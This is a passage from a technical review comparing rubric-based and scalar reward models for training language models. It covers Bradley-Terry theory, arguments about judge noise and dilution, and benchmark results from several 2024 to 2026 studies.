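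Scoring each criterion in a separate call cost more but did not clearly improve accuracy. Across 27 comparisons with human labels, only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and both favoured the single call. Both came from the same set of learner essays, where scoring the whole rubric in one call raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The experiment measured agreement with human graders and did not train any policies, so it doesn't rule out a benefit in training. It suggests that researchers should test separate calls before paying for them.

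Repeated sampling can require far more compute. With 25 samples per item, grading responses in the checklist study took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Training each policy on the same kind of machine took about 3 hours. Cutting the samples to five reduced the grading time to 40 hours.

Cheaper judges may make these choices less pressing. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", which write no text and return a probability for each possible verdict on every criterion in one request. The language model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But both kinds of judge tend to make the same mistakes. On the errors that either decision model was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict more than 85% of the time, so using one kind to check the other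 would catch few of these errors.

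## Why scoring criteria separately could give a better signal, and when it cannot

Under ideal conditions, a scalar reward model and a factored rubric reward train a policy identically. Any benefit from scoring criteria separately must therefore come from something those conditions leave out.

### When the two rewards are the same

Suppose people care about two qualities of a medical answer, accuracy and clarity, and weight them 0.7 and 0.3. The true quality of an answer is then

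u = 0.7a + 0.3c

where a is 1 if the answer is accurate and 0 if it isn't, and c does the same for clarity. Suppose also that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer one answer to another with probability σ(u₁ − u₂). Four answers to one prompt cover every combination.

| Answer | Accurate | Clear | True quality | Chance of beating answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 0.731 |
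| B | Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| D | No | No | 0 | – |

A factored reward with the right weights and a perfect judge computes the true quality directly. A scalar reward model learns only from people's choices, but those are enough. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a measure of the mismatch between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones on every pair that people compare.

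The model must therefore predict that B beats D with probability 0.668, which requires B to score exactly 0.7 more than D. By the same reasoning, A must score 1.0 more than D, and C must score 0.3 more. The scores therefore equal the true quality plus a constant. The constant makes no difference under GRPO, so both rewards produce the same updates.

The argument also holds when there are ten qualities, or when an answer's true overall quality isn't a sum of them. If clarity counts only when an answer is accurate, a scalar model can learn that from the choices, but no weighted sum of separate verdicts on accuracy and clarity can express it.

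### What the ideal conditions leave out

Real preference data are limited, and a scalar model has to learn from them both how to recognise an accurate answer and how much accuracy matters, whereas a judge may already be able to recognise one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the amount of data needed depends on the margin between the responses in a pair and on how well the comparisons connect the responses. Larger margins make a reward easier to learn. Fang and colleagues give the classical version of the second condition, in which comparisons determine the gap in strength between two players only if a chain of matches links them. Sun and colleagues add that the classical theory doesn't apply directly to a single network that scores every prompt.

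More data won't help if the preference pairs consistently favor the wrong features. Suppose a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model independently writes every rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the ideal Bradley-Terry score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the strong model would write the response and the probability that the weak model would. A stylistic habit that is more common in the strong model's responses therefore raises the score even if it doesn't improve the answer.

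People's choices may also differ from what they would prefer on reflection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who fall back on a default, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers, when they aren't paying full attention. If the default is consistent, Bradley-Terry scores can fit the choices perfectly and still rank some pairs incorrectly.

When raters judge some pairs less carefully than others, there may be no set of scores that fits all their choices. Suppose careful raters' choices would imply that response A scores 1 point above B, and B scores 1 point above C. A should then score 2 points above C, but if raters skim that pair, their choices may imply a gap of only 0.5. Bradley-Terry training fits compromise scores, which can reverse the ranking that careful raters would give. A criterion written by a physician could correct such errors because it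 adds information that the choices don't contain.

These are advantages of rubrics over preference data, but most of them come from the written criteria and the judge's knowledge. A judge that reads the whole rubric and returns one score has both. To improve on that, separate scoring must make judging more accurate or keep the weights consistent.

### The dilution argument

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge's overall verdict dilutes the evidence about each criterion. It models a judge that compares two responses on one criterion and prefers the first with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true gap on that criterion and the slope β measures the judge's sensitivity. A whole-rubric comparison uses the same formula, but Δ is replaced by the weighted average of the gaps on all the criteria.

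Suppose a rubric for short stories has four equally weighted criteria, and two stories differ only in originality, by 1. With a slope of 2, a separate comparison on originality favours the more original story with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The average gap across the four criteria is only 0.25, so a whole-rubric comparison favours that story with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. Measured by Fisher information, which Motwani and colleagues use, the whole-rubric verdict carries about 14% as much information about the originality gap as the separate verdict.

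They describe the analysis as informal, and it assumes that both kinds of comparison have the same slope. But a judge that considers all four criteria and notices a clear difference on one might be as confident about which story is better overall as about that criterion. The slope for the overall comparison would then be 8, and the probability would also be 0.88.

Summing the criterion scores creates a more serious problem. The two stories are equal on the other three criteria, so a judge that has to pick a winner on each must choose at random, and those random verdicts count toward the total. The table below applies the same assumptions to several rewards, treating verdicts as independent and breaking tied totals at random.

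| Reward | Verdicts used | Chance of favouring the better story |
|---|---|---|
| Originality only | 1 | 0.88 |
| Whole rubric, judged once | 1 | 0.62 |
| Four criteria, equal weights | 4 | 0.64 |
| Whole rubric, judged four times | 4 | 0.68 |
| Four criteria, half the weight on originality | 4 | 0.83 |
| Four criteria, half the weight on another criterion | 4 | 0.55 |

Summing the separate verdicts with equal weights is barely better than using one whole-rubric verdict, and worse than asking for the whole-rubric verdict four times. Separate scoring would do better if the judge could reliably declare a tie on the three criteria where the responses are equal. Otherwise, the argument supports basing the reward on one criterion at a time, which helps only when the responses differ on that criterion.

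Motwani and colleagues also prove that, for a small training step, the gain in quality depends on how reliably the judge's comparisons favour the response that is better overall. In the story example, the whole-rubric comparison beats chance by 0.12, while the four separate comparisons beat it by 0.10 on average. Extra information about originality helps only if the reward uses it.

### What the Rubric Curriculum RL experiments found

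Motwani and colleagues' method does concentrate the reward. In their main experiments, the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes eight stories for each prompt, and a fixed copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, and each new criterion takes half the total weight.

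They chose 100 steps after training policies on single criteria. The policies kept improving on the criterion they were trained on, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

Their experiments test the effects of introducing criteria gradually (the curriculum) and of using comparisons instead of absolute scores. The two fiction columns below show how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's on two benchmarks. The HealthBench columns show improvement over the original model, on the full benchmark and on a subset of criteria that several physicians validated.

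| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench | HealthBench consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-rubric score, no curriculum | 57.5% | 61.1% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Comparisons, no curriculum | 69.6% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Absolute scores with curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Comparisons with curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

In fiction, most of the gain came from replacing absolute scores with comparisons. Adding the curriculum slightly lowered the FictionBench result with absolute scores and raised it by 4.3 points with comparisons. A difference of that size could easily be chance, because three runs that introduced the criteria in random orders ranged from 73.9% to 81.0%. Removing the extra weight on the newest criterion lowered the result by only 1.8 points, although that weight should be important if the dilution argument is right.

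The HealthBench results are more favourable. With absolute scores, the curriculum beat the whole-rubric score by 5 points on the full benchmark and by 16 points on the consensus subset. Motwani and colleagues note that health criteria are easier to verify than literary ones, which would make comparisons less necessary.

Dilution could explain the HealthBench gain, but so could the curriculum's changing target, which gives the policy less time to exploit any one criterion. Telling these apart would require a run that scored all 13 criteria separately, with equal weights, from the first step, and the researchers don't report one. Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs of stories and preferred the full method to the original model 70.5% of the time, but this doesn't show which part of the method was responsible.

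### Does adding up verdicts cancel the judge's errors?

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different argument, that errors on separate criteria partly cancel in the total. Suppose the judge's score on every criterion contains an independent random error with an average of zero and a variance of τ². The error in the weighted average then has a variance of τ²/M, where

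M = (Σwⱼ)² / Σwⱼ²

and wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. M is the effective number of criteria. With ten equal weights it is 10, so the typical error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2. Unequal weights reduce the benefit. The six positive criteria in the sodium bicarbonate rubric, with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, count as 5.5.

Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors do not average away. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of ρ, then n equally weighted criteria are worth only

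n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten criteria are worth 2.7, and even a hundred would be worth only 3.3.

Some correlation is likely. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a halo effect, in which judges tend to give similar scores to all the criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that verdicts on similarly worded criteria remain related after accounting for a response's quality. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had an average correlation of 0.60 across 210 attempts. That figure can't be used as ρ, because an agent that does good work will score well on several criteria. But it suggests that a rubric measures fewer distinct qualities than it has items, and the study estimates two or three.

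Measuring a judge's random error requires repeated verdicts on the same response. If a judge passes four of eight responses on a criterion, a single round of judging can't show whether it would pass the same four every time or whether its verdicts are random. *RAR^2* (2026) therefore repeats each verdict several times to separate stable differences between responses from the judge's inconsistency. Repetition can't detect a judge that misreads a criterion the same way every time.

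Averaging ten samples of a whole-rubric score reduces its random error just as averaging ten independent verdicts would, so an experiment that compares ten verdicts with one overall score partly measures the benefit of more judging. A fair test of the noise argument would use repeated overall scores and give both rewards the same amount of judging. Separate criteria could still give a better signal, because repeated overall scores may share a misunderstanding that more specific questions would avoid, but that has to be tested.

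Bhattarai and colleagues' judge scores all 5 to 10 of a rubric's criteria in one call, the arrangement most likely to produce a halo effect. The judge also runs at a low temperature, which makes its output more repeatable, so there may be little random error to cancel.

They also argue that a rubric allows more levels of partial credit. With suitably uneven weights, ten yes/no criteria can produce up to 1,024 different totals, while a pass-or-fail check can produce only two scores. This is an advantage over pass-or-fail rewards, but not over a scalar reward model, whose score can already take any value. Bhattarai and colleagues accept that their method is still "scalar RL", in which the policy receives only the total.

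The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientific documents. Only the judge was given the source passage. On unseen questions, the model's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a model trained on example answers. Its accuracy also rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the difficult science questions in GPQA, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on the MATH benchmark.

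These results show that training on a rubric can work, but they do not show that separate scoring was the reason, because there was only one rubric-trained run and no policy trained on a whole-rubric score. Much of the benefit may come from the source passage, which a judge giving a single score could also have used. Part of the GPQA gain may come from handling the test format better, since the original model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

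### Are scalar rewards "structurally inadequate"?

Chen and colleagues go further in their survey, calling scalar rewards "not merely suboptimal but structurally inadequate" for training modern language models. They cite two results. The first concerns errors among the highest-scoring responses under heavy optimisation. The second, which they present as mathematical confirmation, is that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. They conclude that a scalar reward will always fail to express some qualities.

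The second result comes from *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), which proposes having a language model write new criteria for each prompt. The paper proves that for any fixed list of criteria, there is a true reward that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. For that reward, no weighted sum predicts better than a constant.

Suppose, for example, that a rubric for the fever question has two criteria, one for calling the situation an emergency and one for sending the parent to hospital, and that a response is good only if it does both or neither. If all four combinations are equally common, half the responses that meet the first criterion are good, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true of the second criterion. Neither criterion predicts quality, and no choice of weights can change that. Adding a third criterion for consistency would solve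 this problem, but the theorem guarantees that there would still be some other reward that no weighting of the three criteria could capture.

This result counts against fixed rubrics, not scalar rewards. The true reward in the theorem is a single number for each response, so a scalar reward can express it by definition. A scalar reward model does end in a weighted sum of internal features, and the theorem would apply if those features were frozen. But training changes the features along with the weights, so they aren't a fixed list. The model may still fail to learn the right reward from limited data, but that is a different problem from being unable to represent it.

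Later in the survey, Chen and colleagues themselves cite the theorem as a fundamental limit on fixed rubrics. Gupta and colleagues make a narrower claim than the survey does. They present their theorems as insight into how fixed-criteria and criteria-free methods can fail, not as evidence against how well those methods work in practice.

The theorem still limits criteria written separately for each prompt. The list for one prompt is finite, so by the same proof it misses some possible reward over the many responses to that prompt. Gupta and colleagues conjecture informally that a model able to keep generating criteria could find the missing criterion, but nothing guarantees that it would.

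Their other main theorem does address scoring without explicit criteria. It compares two weighted sums of the same number of features and shows that the sum with only relevant features predicts quality better than the one with some irrelevant features. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the method with written criteria has the relevant features. Experiments are needed to test whether written criteria are more relevant than the features a scalar reward model learns.

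## Reward models trained on matched data, with and without criteria

One way to test whether explicit criteria improve a reward model is to train two models on the same prompts and responses and give criteria to only one. Better prompts or responses then can't explain a difference between the models. Several studies come close to this design, but in each the models also differ in something other than the criteria.

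### Ratings and preferences

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA made an early attempt in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collecting two kinds of label for the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in writing.

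The ratings suit a regression model, which learns to predict them by minimising squared error, and the choices suit a Bradley-Terry model. The team built both kinds of model on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For Bradley-Terry training, they dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no overall preference, leaving 6,766 pairs.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
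| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With these weights, Bradley-Terry training almost matched regression. The amount of information in the labels therefore mattered more than whether they were ratings or comparisons.

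Scoring five attributes did no better than giving one score. The attributes are a simple fixed set of criteria, so this is early evidence that scoring more qualities does not help by itself. But the models differ by only a point or two, on a benchmark where good reward models get similar scores, so the ranking could easily change on another benchmark. Wang and colleagues also note that attributes can conflict, and that a developer has to choose weights to combine the five scores into one reward.

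Combining ratings and comparisons worked best. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparisons contained information that the ratings did not. Exaggerating the change in weights between the regression model and the final one then raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

### From five attributes to a thousand principles

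Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, replaced the fixed attributes with 1,414 principles, most one to three words long, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". They started with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three annotators' written comments on each response. A language model extracted principles from the comments, along with a yes or no verdict on each, and had to quote the supporting words.

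The team kept a principle only if every other annotator's comments on the response contained a similar one. This reduced 1.2 million candidates to about 100,000, or 33,000 counting matching principles once. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and the majority agreed with the extracted principle and verdict 88.9% of the time.

The reward model, built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads a prompt, a response and one principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its reward is

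log P(yes) − log P(no)

so a 90% probability of "yes" gives 2.2 and a 60% probability gives 0.4. This takes only one token of output, so the model is about as fast as an ordinary scalar reward model.

The researchers compared the multi-principle model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. To separate the effect of the yes/no format from the effect of having many principles, they also trained a model with the same format but only one principle, helpfulness. The second row from the bottom of the table shows the results when the multi-principle model had to judge everything by "accuracy of information".

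| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hardest part | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no, helpfulness only | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Yes/no, many principles, tested with accuracy only | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Yes/no, many principles, tested with the best-fitting one | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

Changing the format raised the scores by 1.4 and 2.5 points. Some of that gain may come from cleaner labels, because the helpfulness model was trained only on responses on which all three annotators agreed. Adding more principles raised the scores by another 3.7 and 4.9 points.

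On RM-Bench, about half of that further gain remained when the test used a single principle, so learning many principles had improved the model in general. On JudgeBench, none of it remained, so the gain there depended entirely on the researchers choosing the principle that best described each category of test question. The Bradley-Terry model received no such information. A team using this method in training would need a reliable way to choose the principle for each prompt.

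Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from questions where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The Bradley-Terry model did better, 89.2 to 85.5, on questions where the right answer has the more attractive style. Stated principles seem to have made the reward less sensitive to style, which helps only when style is misleading.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, with each kind of reward. On Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult general prompts, its score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with principles and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model. The principle model in this experiment was a different version that reasons at length before its verdict, so the two rewards differed in both the principle and the reasoning. The result supports a reward with a stated principle and written reasoning, but it doesn't test a factored rubric reward, because the experiment used one principle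 per prompt and never added up verdicts.

### Attribute ratings as extra training labels

ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, scores several attributes and combines the scores. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes its two training stages. The model first learns to predict ratings on each attribute. A small gating layer then learns from preference pairs how to weight the scores, and the weights can change with the input. For example, the layer might put most of the weight on correctness for a question about a drug dose, and more on verbosity for a request for a short summary.

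ArmoRM resembles a factored reward with learned weights, except that a trained network replaces the written criteria and the judge. It learned its attributes from 585,400 examples and the gate that weights them from about a million, and it scored 90.4 on RewardBench. We can't tell from that score whether the separate attributes helped, because there is no plain scalar model trained on the same data to compare it with.

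Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, made a closer comparison. Their model is a single network with two outputs, or heads. One gives a preference score r and the other gives a list of attribute scores a. Training minimises the sum of two losses, each averaged over its own dataset:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + ‖a(x, y) − ratings‖²

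The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second is the squared error on the attribute ratings. Both heads read the same internal features, so each loss also changes the features the other head uses. Training on ratings leads the network to represent distinctions that a chosen-or-rejected label does not separate, such as the difference between a wrong answer and one that is only long. Preference pairs are much easier to collect, and they train the network to recognize which responses are better overall where ratings are scarce.

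Two theorems support this account, but only weakly. The first shows that a response's average attribute score is at least c·r − ε, where r is its preference score, so a high preference score guarantees a minimum average. But the proof assumes bounded features, and a large enough ε then always exists, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is small. The second shows that joint training makes both heads more accurate when data are plentiful, but it assumes that one set of features is ideal for both tasks.

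With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 preference pairs, training jointly on preferences and attribute ratings raised the preference head's RewardBench score from 64.2 to 71.0. With 400,000 pairs, the score rose from 68.2 to 72.8. The plain model never saw the attribute ratings. Another method, which trains the reward model to generate text as a second task, reached 69.5 and 71.5 without any ratings. Much of the gain may therefore come from having any second task.

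The attribute head's score improved even more, from 66.0 to 79.9 with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 pairs. An 8-billion-parameter joint model with a learned gate matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 using only 20,000 rated examples.

Zhang and colleagues matched the training text more closely when they tested the rewards on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the Gemma reward models on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs and used attribute ratings only for examples already in that set, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. They trained a policy against each reward on prompts from a second dataset, and separately used each reward to pick the best of up to 405 responses. In place of human judgement, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the second dataset.

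The joint model beat every alternative in both tests. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model for picking the best response, because the separate attribute model was weak. With a larger Mistral base, the plain model no longer showed clear over-optimisation, though the joint model still did better.

The preference head alone worked about as well as the average of both heads. The attribute ratings improved the network during training, but a developer could then discard the separate attribute scores and train the policy on the preference head's scalar score.

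### Writing a rubric before the verdict

Other reward models write a rubric before choosing the better of two responses, so they test written criteria rather than factored scoring.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and the other to judge a pair of responses using that rubric. This system, Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.7 for the best judge of similar size that reasons before its verdict and 57.7 for Qwen3-8B writing its own rubrics without this training.

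Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the average to 74.8 with Rubric-ARM, described in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained the two copies in turn, rewarding the judge for choosing the preferred response and the writer when its rubric led the judge to that choice.

Training also rewards the Rubric-ARM judge for explaining its assessment of every criterion before it decides. Removing this reward lowered the average to 72.6, which is at most weak evidence that considering criteria separately helps. About three quarters of the drop came from a single test of precise instructions, and when the judge voted five times, removing the reward lowered the average by only 0.7 points.

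Neither study's main comparison includes a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. The judges used for comparison had different base models and training data. The strongest of them, RM-R1, also writes criteria before judging, so outperforming it doesn't show that criteria help.

Extra computing time probably doesn't explain Rubric-ARM's lead over these judges. On 100 prompts, Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds, while the 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 took 171 to 260 seconds because they write much longer reasoning. A scalar reward model would still need far less computing time than either.

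Both teams used their rewards to choose pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. The table compares the resulting policies with one trained using an off-the-shelf Skywork scalar model from 2024. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. The last column averages four scores from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

| Reward used to choose pairs | IFEval | General instructions |
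|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 77.3 | 41.0 |
| Skywork scalar model | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 48.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 51.7 |

Rubrics helped most clearly with checkable instructions, where the scalar model made the policy slightly worse. On general instructions, Rubric-RM and the older Skywork model each did better on two of the four scores.

*CDRRM* includes a better-controlled comparison of three judges, all built on Qwen3-8B with the same training settings. The judge without a rubric averaged 76.4 on three benchmarks. The judge with a rubric written in one step averaged 79.0, and the judge with rubrics based on a detailed comparison of the two responses averaged 85.8.

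The largest gain came from the detailed comparison. In one example, a user asked for an executive summary, and one of the two responses stopped mid-sentence. The rubric's first rule was that the summary must not be cut off. The model that wrote this rule had already found the decisive flaw, which left little for the judge to decide. Writing such a rubric is partly judging the responses, so nobody can do it before seeing them. To use these rubrics with GRPO, a developer would need to write new ones as the policy produced new responses.

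The number of criteria had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers randomly deleted up to three criteria from the training rubrics and retrained the judge, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%.

*CDRRM* also reports that its best version scored 83.4 on the hardest part of RM-Bench, while the best scalar reward model in the comparison scored 54.3. But the comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose Llama version scored 86.5.

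### The same preferences, with and without a rubric

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) ran the best-matched test of these rubric-writing judges. They trained one judge with rubrics and one without, starting from the same base model and using the same 5,000 preference pairs. They ran the experiment with two base models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and three random seeds. Both judges reason in writing before they decide, and GRPO rewards them for choosing the preferred response.

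In C2, the base model writes 16 rubrics for each pair, so none are needed from people or larger models. C2 then measures how each rubric changes the base model's margin, which is the log probability it gives the correct choice minus the log probability it gives the wrong one. A rubric is helpful if the margin with it is positive and higher than without it, and misleading if the margin with it is negative and lower than without it.

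Suppose the margin without a rubric is 0.5, which means a 62% chance of choosing the correct response. A rubric that raises the margin to 1.2 (77%) is helpful, and one that lowers it to −0.4 (40%) is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 0.3 is neither, because the model still scores the correct response higher.

DPO trains the rubric writer on the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. The judge learns to classify rubrics as helpful or misleading and to pick the better response. If it classifies a rubric as misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

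The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Trained judge, rubrics from the untrained base model | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| Trained judge, rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model | 70.4 | 78.4 |

C2 beat the judge without rubrics by 3.3 and 3.8 points, far more than the variation between seeds. C2 generated more than twice as much text, but it still led by about 2 to 3 points on RewardBench when the other judge matched its compute by voting several times.

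Better rubrics explain only part of C2's lead. Kawabata and Sugawara also tested C2's rubric writer with the ordinary trained judge on three of the benchmarks. This combination beat the judge without rubrics by 1.3 points with Tulu3 and 1.6 with Qwen3, while the full system beat it by 3.1 and 4.0. About three fifths of the full system's gain therefore depended on a judge that had learned when to ignore a rubric.

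That skill matters because a poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. On 300 difficult pairs, the Qwen3 judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had graded as good, and 49.3% with rubrics it had graded as poor. The gap is partly circular, since GPT-5 graded rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one. In a blind check of 80 rubrics from C2's trained writer, the researchers found at least one error in 47.5%, down from 65% for the base model.

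Tulu3's large gain with a bigger model's rubrics also calls for caution, because it may come from the bigger model's knowledge of the correct answer rather than from the criteria themselves. The rubric writer sees both responses and begins by analyzing what an ideal answer would contain, so its rubrics can pass that knowledge to the weaker judge.

Policies trained with the judges showed the same advantage. Kawabata and Sugawara used each judge to choose among eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, then trained the base models on the results with DPO. The Tulu3 policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 25.0% when trained with C2 and 19.0% when trained with the judge that used no rubrics. For Qwen3, the rates were 40.9% and 38.2%. This is good evidence that rubrics can improve a judge that already reasons, but the experiment didn't test a Bradley-Terry model or a reward that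 adds up separate verdicts.

### Criteria or written reasoning

Both judges in the C2 experiment reason in writing, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning itself contributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that written reasoning could hurt. Models trained to write a human-style justification before choosing between two responses scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while those trained to give only the choice scored 90.0. The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. However, the models that wrote justifications learned to imitate human explanations from a small dataset, whereas later judges such as C2 are rewarded for reaching the correct verdict.

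*RLBFF* also tests a judge that learned from the same prompts and responses but reasons without stated principles, so the results roughly separate the two effects. PrincipleBench, the last column below, contains 487 pairs that test accuracy and other qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition.

| Reward model | Stated principle | Written reasoning | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
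|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 70B | No | No | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Reasoning judge, 49B | No | Yes | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
| Principle model, 70B | Yes | No | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Principle model with reasoning, 32B | Yes | Yes | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness, adding principles and adding reasoning improved on the Bradley-Terry model by similar amounts, and the model with both did best. On PrincipleBench, both reasoning models did worse than the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which are usually trained on mathematics and programming, give too much weight to correctness and too little to other qualities.

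The four models differ in size and base model, and the 49B judge was scored more strictly on JudgeBench and PrincipleBench, where it had to pick the same response in both presentation orders. The principle models also had the advantage of a principle chosen to suit each category. Even so, the principle model without reasoning beat the Bradley-Terry model on all three benchmarks and ran about as fast. The reasoning models were roughly a hundred times slower.

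## Checklist rewards against off-the-shelf scalar reward models

Developers can download a scalar reward model instead of training one, so they often have to decide whether a rubric reward would train a better policy than a ready-made model. The results in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* are more mixed than its title suggests, and they depend heavily on what the policy is meant to do.

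### How the checklist study compared rewards

The researchers took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the checklists and judged the responses, using 25 samples per checklist item, with program checks where possible. The response with the higher weighted average became the chosen response.

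Because pairs of very similar responses offer little to learn from, the researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest score gap on any single checklist item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

They then repeated the procedure with other ways of picking the preferred response in each pair. Two were scalar reward models: the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024, which ranked 4th on RewardBench in July 2025, and the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, which ranked 24th. For these, they kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gap in score. A third was a holistic judge, which used the same 72-billion-parameter model with almost the same prompt and 25 samples, but no checklist.

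The first three benchmarks in the table below test instruction following. FollowBench measures how often a response satisfies every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general chat by measuring how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference model's. Both also have a version that adjusts for style or length.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Skywork 27B | ArmoRM 8B | Holistic judge | Checklists |
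|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, style-adjusted | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

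### Checklists for constraints, Skywork for chat

The checklist reward was the only one to improve the policy on every benchmark. Its advantage was clearest on FollowBench, where both scalar reward models made the policy slightly worse. FollowBench has five levels of difficulty, each adding a constraint. Skywork lowered the policy's score most at the easiest level, from 87.4 to 79.6. At the hardest level, Skywork raised the score from 54.4 to 56.5, and checklists raised it to 61.8.

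The other two wins are less secure. The researchers say their models' IFEval scores varied moderately, so small differences are probably noise. On InFoBench, checklists led ArmoRM by only 0.6 points. In Xu and colleagues' own evaluation, the released checklist policy scored 81.5 instead of 84.1, and the untrained policy scored 76.0 instead of 78.1. The checklist policy still improved on the untrained one, but both scores changed by more than 2 points between evaluations, much more than the 0.6-point lead over ArmoRM.

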